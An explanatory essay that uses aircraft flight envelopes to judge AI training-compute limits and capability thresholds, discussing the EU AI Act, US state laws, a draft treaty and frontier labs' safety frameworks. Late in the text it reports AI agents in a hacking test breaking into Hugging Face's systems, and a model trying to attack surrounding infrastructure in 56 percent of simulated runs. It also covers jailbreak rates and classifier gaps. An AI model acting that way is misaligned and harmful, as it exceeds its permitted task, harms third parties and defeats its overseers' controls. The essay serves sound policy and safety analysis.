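# Can training-compute limits and capability thresholds bound untested AI behavior?

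## What an operating envelope is and what could serve as one for AI

An operating envelope is the range of measured conditions within which engineers have tested a system's behavior or can predict it with a margin for error. Reactor operators keep temperature and pressure within such a range, and pilots keep speed and load within one. The envelope matters most for conditions nobody has tested. No test crew has flown an airliner at every permitted combination of speed, weight and load, but a limited number of tests, and a theory that connects them, are enough for airlines to carry passengers.

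AI developers have a harder version of the same problem. They test a language model, a program that produces text and computer code, on a finite set of tasks, then release it to millions of people who will use it in ways the testers never thought of. They also train successors whose abilities they can only forecast. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed limits that might bound this untested behavior the way speed and load limits bound an aircraft's. Judging those proposals requires knowing why aircraft limits work.

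### The flight envelope

Engineers use two quantities, airspeed and load factor, to describe what an aircraft can safely do. The load factor, n, is the lift on the wing divided by the weight of the aircraft. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, draws the permitted combinations as a closed shape on a chart of airspeed against load factor, called the V–n diagram. For a large airliner, the top and bottom of the shape lie at load factors of about 2.5 and −1. The right-hand edge is the never-exceed speed, marked by a red line on the pilot's airspeed indicator. The left-hand edge is the stall speed, below which the wing can no longer produce the lift the maneuver needs. Stall speed rises with the square root of n, so an airliner that stalls at 120 knots in level flight would stall at 120 × √2.5,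 or about 190 knots, in a pull-up at a load factor of 2.5. At any slower speed, the wing stalls before the pilot can overload it.

The load limits are well below the loads that would break the structure. US airworthiness rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), define the limit load as the largest load expected in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The structure must also survive 1.5 times that load, called the ultimate load, for at least three seconds. A wing with a limit of 2.5 g must therefore hold at 3.75 g. This gap is a safety margin, which designers deliberately keep between a limit and the point where they expect harm.

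The figure of 1.5 came from experience more than from theory. It has no single origin, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The US Air Corps adopted it in the 1930s, when aircraft with roughly that much spare strength were already flying safely. The three engineers say the margin is meant to cover only loads above the limit that a crew meets by accident, the bending those loads cause, and parts that come out slightly thinner than the calculation assumed, not mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design or faulty manufacture. So the margin protects a crew that strays somewhat past a correctly placed limit, but engineers cannot count on it if they have put the limit in the wrong place.

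Flight tests then widen the envelope in steps. For the second flight of the X-59, an experimental supersonic jet, in March 2026, NASA (2026) planned to return first to a condition the aircraft had already flown, about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, and only then to try 260 mph at 20,000 feet. By late May the jet had reached Mach 0.95, just under the speed of sound, and the team reviewed the results before going on. *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time* (Wall, 2026) reports that it passed the speed of sound on June 5, at about Mach 1.1. By its 25th flight, in August, it had also reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, and NASA found that measured loads and stability margins closely matched the predictions. That agreement matters more than the small size of the steps, because if the measurements had drifted from the predictions, the team would have had little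 reason to trust its forecast for even a small next step.

Test organizations build pauses into the sequence for this reason. In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, Hashii and Thompson describe control-room engineers who keep a flight within its test limits and predict how the aircraft will respond at the next test point. Hashii and Thompson suggest a planned "stop and consider" point after tests at 80 percent of the design limit load, before testing at 100 percent.

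### Four conditions for a limit that bounds untested behavior

A speed or load limit works because several things are true at once, and each of them could fail. Generalized from aircraft, they give four conditions that a limit must meet:

1. *Measurability.* People can measure the limited quantity before the system passes the limit.
2. *No bypass.* No route to the dangerous region avoids the limited quantity.
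3. *Predictability.* Behavior between tested points, and just beyond them, is predictable.
4. *Control.* Someone can hold the system within the limit.

The simplest requirement is that operators can measure the limited quantity before it crosses the limit. A pilot who sees the airspeed needle approaching the red line can slow down. An instrument that registered excess speed only after the tail had come off would warn the pilot too late to prevent the accident.

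A speed limit on its own would fail the no-bypass condition. Below the maneuvering speed, the wing stalls before the controls can overload it, but Embry-Riddle warns that severe gusts can still produce high loads, which is why designers work out a separate envelope for gusts. Zipay and colleagues list a Boeing 707 that broke up over Japan in 1966 when turbulence loaded it considerably beyond its design limit. Load is the better quantity to limit, because a hard turn, a dive or a gust can break a wing only by putting too much load on it.

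Any claim about untested behavior depends mostly on predictability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope*, an airliner must meet the strength requirements at every combination of speed and load on and within the V–n boundary. Nobody can test every combination, so engineers use analysis for the rest. The rules allow analysis alone only for the kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable.

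Even aircraft do not always behave predictably near the edge of their operating envelope. Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow and the flexing structure reinforce each other until something breaks. Kehoe (1995) warns in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that engineers cannot accurately extrapolate the trend in damping (how quickly a vibration dies away) to higher speeds. A test that shakes the aircraft too gently can also miss flutter. In one 1950s program, a crew shook a tail fin with rudder pulses and saw nothing wrong, but small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower than the crew had already tested.

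*Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for airplanes to be free from flutter at speeds up to 15 percent above the design dive speed. Test crews should look for a clear trend in damping as speed rises, and fly more test points if they cannot find one. A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft may skip the flutter flight test only if the changes are minor and analysis or ground tests show that their effect is negligible. An operating envelope therefore applies to a particular design, and extending it to a modified design requires evidence.

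Pilots usually provide the control, but they sometimes lose it. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 became disoriented after an engine failed, and the aircraft survived a 30,000-foot dive that reached as much as 5 g, twice the usual limit for a large airliner. With more dependable control, an airplane can be designed for lower loads. The Code of Federal Regulations permits this if features of the airplane make it impossible to exceed those loads in flight.

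A system can meet each of the four conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Aircraft meet them well enough, and where they meet one badly, as with flutter, engineers compensate with wider margins and extra tests.

### How developers make and use a language model

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. It uses them to compute which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, the developer shows the model trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce its prediction errors. The model gains most of its general knowledge at this stage. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task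 and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

When the finished model is used, it answers or acts by performing a computation called inference, which normally leaves its parameters unchanged. Developers also connect models to tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or another company's software. A model with tools can carry out a long task in many steps, so its behavior includes actions as well as text. Even with the same parameters, a model can behave quite differently when it has a new tool, new instructions or more time to work.

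Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP, that go into training a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens such a total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple estimate:

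training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has two parts. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then needs a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this takes about 4 more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for them only the active part counts.) A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

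6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The example would need about 33,000 A100s running for a week at that speed, and more in practice because chips run below their rated speed in real training runs.

The developer chooses both inputs to the formula before the run begins, so it can estimate the total in advance. This helps make training compute measurable, but it doesn't settle which operations to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier experiments and post-training. Heim and Koessler defend this practice partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. Since they wrote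 in 2024, developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so leaving out post-training now makes a larger difference. Inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting, is a separate quantity. By the same arithmetic, it comes to about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion per token for the model in the example, and the total grows with every token the model reads or writes.

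### Capability, propensity and the kinds of limit

A model's behavior depends on its capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Two models may be equally capable of writing software that breaks into a bank, but one refuses nearly every request for it and the other complies. Capability is comparable to the strength of an aircraft's wing, but aircraft have no close parallel to propensity.

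A limit that actually held capability down would put an upper bound on behavior, because a model that cannot write break-in software will not write it, whatever its propensities and whoever asks. But the limit would do little to constrain how a model uses the capabilities it has. A model able to do a great deal of harm may do none for years, then do some when a user, a tool or an unfamiliar situation brings out a tendency that the tests did not cover. Bounding that behavior would require evidence about the model's propensities that holds up outside test conditions.

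Limits also differ in what happens when a developer reaches them. On an airspeed indicator, the yellow arc marks speeds a pilot may fly only in smooth air and with caution, and the red line marks the speed the pilot may not exceed. A compute trigger works like the yellow arc, in that training above a stated amount of compute brings extra duties, such as testing or reporting to a government. A compute cap works like the red line and forbids training above a stated amount. Heim and Koessler argue for triggers as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, and they do not think compute alone should generally decide which safeguards a model ends up with. The difference matters for the envelope analogy because a cap, if it holds, keeps developers out of a region nobody has tested, while a trigger lets them in and protects only through the duties attached to it.

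The three main candidates for an AI operating envelope each restrict a different quantity. A limit on training compute restricts an input, either as a cap or as a trigger, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A capability threshold restricts a measured result. It is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own published safety framework requires it to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Staged scaling restricts the gap in capability between one tested model and the next. Developers raise capability in limited steps and test between them, much as NASA raised the speed and altitude of the X-59 in stages.

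## The case for limiting training compute

Training compute is the only one of the three quantities that a developer can calculate before the model exists, so a limit on it can take effect before the risky step, as an airspeed limit does. Developers also have a financial reason to calculate it carefully. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

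Limiting training compute makes sense only if compute helps predict what a model will be able to do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many models. As training compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls in a regular way. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can cause more harm, because people can misuse them in more ways and because more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a first filter, because regulators can't measure the better proxies cheaply or early.

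Supporters of compute limits also argue that a developer might evade a benchmark-based rule by tuning its model to score badly, but cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, given the same architecture and training method. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

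An operating envelope does not need all of this. Sparing small firms is sensible policy, but it does not help bound a model's behavior. Compute can be counted in advance, which satisfies the measurability condition. Outside verification helps with control, since someone other than the developer can check that a run stays within the limit. Resistance to bypass and predictability are harder to establish. The argument that the limit is hard to bypass holds only while methods stay fixed, and methods improve every year. Scaling laws forecast loss, but a regulator needs to know what the model can do, and Heim and Koessler accept that abilities can jump, or seem to, while loss declines gradually.

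### What the existing triggers require

The European Union has the lower of the main legal thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The example model from the previous section, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would fall below this threshold but would exceed it if trained on 24 trillion tokens.

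Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider generally counts all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including post-training and the generation of synthetic training data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out evaluations and failed experiments. It may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, so a small model can get much of its ability from a training run that its own total omits. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, a small margin compared with the tenfold difference between the European threshold and the higher American one.

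A provider must estimate training compute before the large pre-training run and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

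The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. In the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials say they intend to start with technical talks with developers and use the formal powers when talks are not enough.

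California and New York both set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A developer above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form on March 27, 2026, has the same revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on.

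None of these laws keeps a model within tested conditions. Once a developer has notified the Commission, it may train with 10^26 FLOP or as much as it can afford, and its duties stay the same. The Commission can order a model off the market on the basis of an evaluation, an incident or a breach of those duties, but not just because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not by the point at which legislators expected harm. The Commission expects that level to change as capabilities increase. The definition therefore moves up whenever somebody builds a stronger model, whatever tests have shown, whereas engineers raise an aircraft's limits after tests have shown that it can withstand more.

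### A cap at 10^24 FLOP

The most developed proposal for a cap on training compute comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted it, and the researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

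The draft has three compute thresholds:

- *10^24 FLOP.* Nobody may carry out a training run above this amount, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body approves for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
- *10^23 FLOP.* Nobody may carry out a post-training run above this amount. The drafters intend this limit for models that exist when the treaty begins.
- *10^22 FLOP.* Above this amount, a run needs advance approval and monitoring.

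In the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would report each run before it began and give the technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The post-training limit is lower because the drafters cannot undo training that has already happened. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 10^23 FLOP is 2 percent of that. This is enough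 for ordinary fine-tuning but not for extended reinforcement learning.

To enforce a limit on total operations, the drafters limit how fast anyone can perform them unobserved. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A small group with undeclared chips could therefore reach the monitored range, but a forbidden run would take it impractically long.

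Two papers offer comparisons for judging how much margin 10^24 FLOP leaves. Scher and colleagues compare it with open models that were near the state of the art in 2025. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
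| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | more than 10^25 | more than 10 |

So the cap is less than a tenth of the training compute of a model that the public has used since 2023, and at most a third of that of the open models. The drafters reason that experience with existing models suggests roughly how much compute appears safe, at least with the methods of mid-2025, and that a lower cap leaves a buffer for better methods.

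Nobody knows how much training compute would produce the kind of system the drafters fear, and they say so. They can measure only how far the cap is below models already in use, so the cap doesn't provide a safety margin in the aircraft engineer's sense. It's closer to keeping a new airliner well inside the speeds that earlier ones have flown, which is a reasonable precaution if the new one has the same design. The approved list of methods is meant to ensure that new models have the same design as earlier ones.

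The table also shows why the list is needed. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a third of GPT-4's compute, yet the drafters place it near the state of the art in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4 appeared. The difference in capability that corresponds to a given difference in compute therefore changes over time.

Another gap in the cap, which Scher and colleagues recognize, is that it restricts new training but not the use of existing models, however large. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures than those in their draft. This is much of the reason they want to stop early.

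### Is compute too crude a measure, and is it changing too fast?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that compute should serve as a filter to pick out models for scrutiny and for some precautions, such as security, but is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine whether anyone may train or release a model. Other industries often base such decisions on risk itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. No one can yet reliably estimate a probability like that for an AI model, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they consider a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

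This does not count against using compute thresholds to trigger further scrutiny. Koessler co-wrote both papers, and the later stages of scrutiny in one are the capability thresholds of the other. Koessler and colleagues also commend the AI Act for using compute mainly as a filter. But a cap does what they advise against, because it makes the amount of compute the only test of whether a training run may go ahead.

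Compute is a crude measure of danger, so a cap can forbid a harmless model or permit a harmful one. A defender of the cap can reply that only the second mistake is dangerous, and that lowering the cap makes it rarer. A lower cap also forbids more harmless models, which is a serious drawback. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out the 50 to 100 models that had passed that mark by mid-2025, and nobody has shown most of them to be a danger to the world. Scher and colleagues accept this because they regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as intolerable. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop before a dangerous model exists. The remaining dispute is mostly about the size of the danger, since a reader who thinks extinction far less likely, or who trusts tests to give warning in time,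 has little reason to accept such a strict limit.

Some harmful models would fall below any cap that governments could tolerate. Heim and Koessler note that specialized AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. A hundredth of 10^25 FLOP is 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the MIRI cap but within the range where inspectors would see the run. The objection from Koessler and colleagues therefore refutes any claim that models under a cap are safe, but it still leaves room for a low cap as a precaution against dangers that grow with scale, which is the purpose of the MIRI draft.

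Sara Hooker argues in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a threshold may soon be obsolete. Experience with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has since given this argument some support. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could identify only a few models above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33, from 12 developers, according to Rijo. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Rijo still gave the figure as 10^25 in October. DeepSeek-R1 also came close to the frontier with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

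Heim and Koessler argue that Hooker's critique gives too little attention to a threshold's purpose as a filter. A filter can miss some models and catch others unnecessarily, provided that somebody reviews the results and corrects them. The AI Act has procedures for both errors, since providers can contest a classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold, though they admit that the right direction isn't obvious. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models above it are harmless, or a growing number of small companies above it, is a reason to raise it. Hooker's objection means that a threshold takes a lot of work to maintain and will filter poorly if regulators neglect it, but thresholds can still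 be useful.

Uncertainty about where danger begins is a reason to set a compute cap lower, and Scher and colleagues give it as one of their reasons. Improvements in training methods are more damaging to a cap, because each one lets a permitted run produce a more capable model. The drafters agree, so the treaty does not rely on the cap alone. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately change the thresholds for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. The treaty would also ban research into better methods for building frontier models.

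Hooker's argument therefore succeeds against a cap that stays fixed while research continues, and the MIRI version depends on its research ban. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. This control would be weaker than control over hardware, because satellites and electricity meters can reveal a data center with 100,000 chips, while a better training algorithm leaves no physical trace until somebody runs it.

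## The case for capability thresholds

A better training algorithm may leave no trace for an inspector to find, but it shows in what the finished model can do. Capability thresholds rely on this because they apply to the dangerous ability itself, whether it came from a larger pre-training run, reinforcement learning, distillation from a parent model or a new tool.

Thresholds therefore do better than compute limits on the no-bypass condition, provided that developers retest after every change that could add ability and the tests reveal everything the model can do. They do worse on measurability, because a developer has to train a model, at least in part, before testing it. A test just before release comes too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company training it.

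In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, a type of policy that sets capability thresholds. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

### From threat model to safeguard

Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons show how the parts of a framework fit together. The company begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes two. In one, individuals or small groups with few resources use a model to obtain a known kind of weapon. In the other, a better-resourced team with expert help creates a new kind.

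The next step is to turn each threat model into a level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) sets the lower threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The upper threshold is a model that can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting any of the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, who could otherwise guide the work.

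Some dangerous capabilities cannot be tested directly without risk, so testers measure performance on related tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

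Someone then has to decide what the results mean. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. The threshold is described in words, and Anthropic has not said which scores correspond to it, so nobody can tell how far 3 out of 10 is from "can replace a leading specialist".

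The last step is to apply safeguards, and for the lower threshold Anthropic uses a package it calls ASL-3. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous material. The company also vets the users it exempts from screening, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and guards the model's parameters against theft. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

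This arrangement restricts who can use the dangerous ability but does not remove it. A threshold used this way does not bound capability, so any bound on harm depends on how good the safeguards are. Safeguards can improve, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated jailbreak finder to match or beat the outsiders it pays. But they can also fail without the developer noticing. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed in August a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

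### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same sequence of steps with different thresholds. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework as the company applied it in 2026, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Abilities with thresholds | Margin below the threshold | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
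| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | No fixed margin | Safeguards, research and reporting; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, each at a High and a Critical level | No fixed margin; precautions begin when a model may be at the level | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
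| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Alert threshold below the critical level | Review of a safety argument before release |

The choice of abilities matters because two developers could build equally dangerous models and only one would cross a threshold. Cyberattacks led OpenAI to delay training in 2026, but Anthropic has no threshold for them, although it does restrict hacking help in its public models.

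Google DeepMind comes closest to building in a safety margin. Its alert threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the size of the margin depends on how fast models improve between tests.

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests should give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of the dangerous level. The company stopped requiring a specific buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing was too immature to show how large one should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company had a reason to drop the figure, since a margin that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But it did not follow the practice of aircraft engineers, who widen the margin when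 they cannot predict flutter.

The frameworks also differ on whether crossing a threshold stops development or release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level, but only until the company has specified safeguards that it judges adequate itself. Google DeepMind can hold back a release if its own reviewers reject the safety argument.

Anthropic once described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. In version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. The stricter measures, including security against theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is when it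 has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The company may still pause at other times.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI first had to apply its top level, Critical, in the summer of 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also counts if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

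The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

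The rating required safeguards against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorized actions, during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the monitored work. It also moved training into more isolated environments and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Acting on the possibility that Astra was Critical gave OpenAI some margin, since the precautions began more than three weeks before it announced on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

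Two days later OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At launch only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring had to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

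The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework led the company to delay a model and add safeguards before releasing it, but it isn't clear how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of an accident in which AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time.

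That accident is a problem for capability thresholds because a model below the highest one caused the harm. OpenAI later built a simulation of the same test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and that Astra never tried. By this measure, Astra, which is above the threshold, behaved better than Sol, which is below it. The threshold ranked the two models correctly by capability, but the accident also depended on the model's propensity to attack.

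### A threshold that nobody could measure well

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that speeds up AI development, which could bring on all the other dangers sooner. It has been the hardest threshold to apply. In 2025 the company had two levels, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. By February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the first level, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

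METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic reached its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time of the February report. The model scored so close to the maximum on most of the autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

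Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at nearly zero. Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, and one never answered the question directly. METR also objected that the survey's title and wording nudged people towards ruling the ability out, and that even AI that fell short of full automation could speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

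METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about the model, but much of it came after the release that the threshold was supposed to guide, too late to justify that decision.

By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had replaced both levels with a single threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's own example, a year of ordinary progress brings 3 times more compute and methods that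 are 3 times more efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Double the rate of progress is two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 2 × 9 = 18-fold.

In July Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if human research slowed to half its old pace and AI tools restored that pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. The company excludes such cases because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is no sign of that. A model also meets the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

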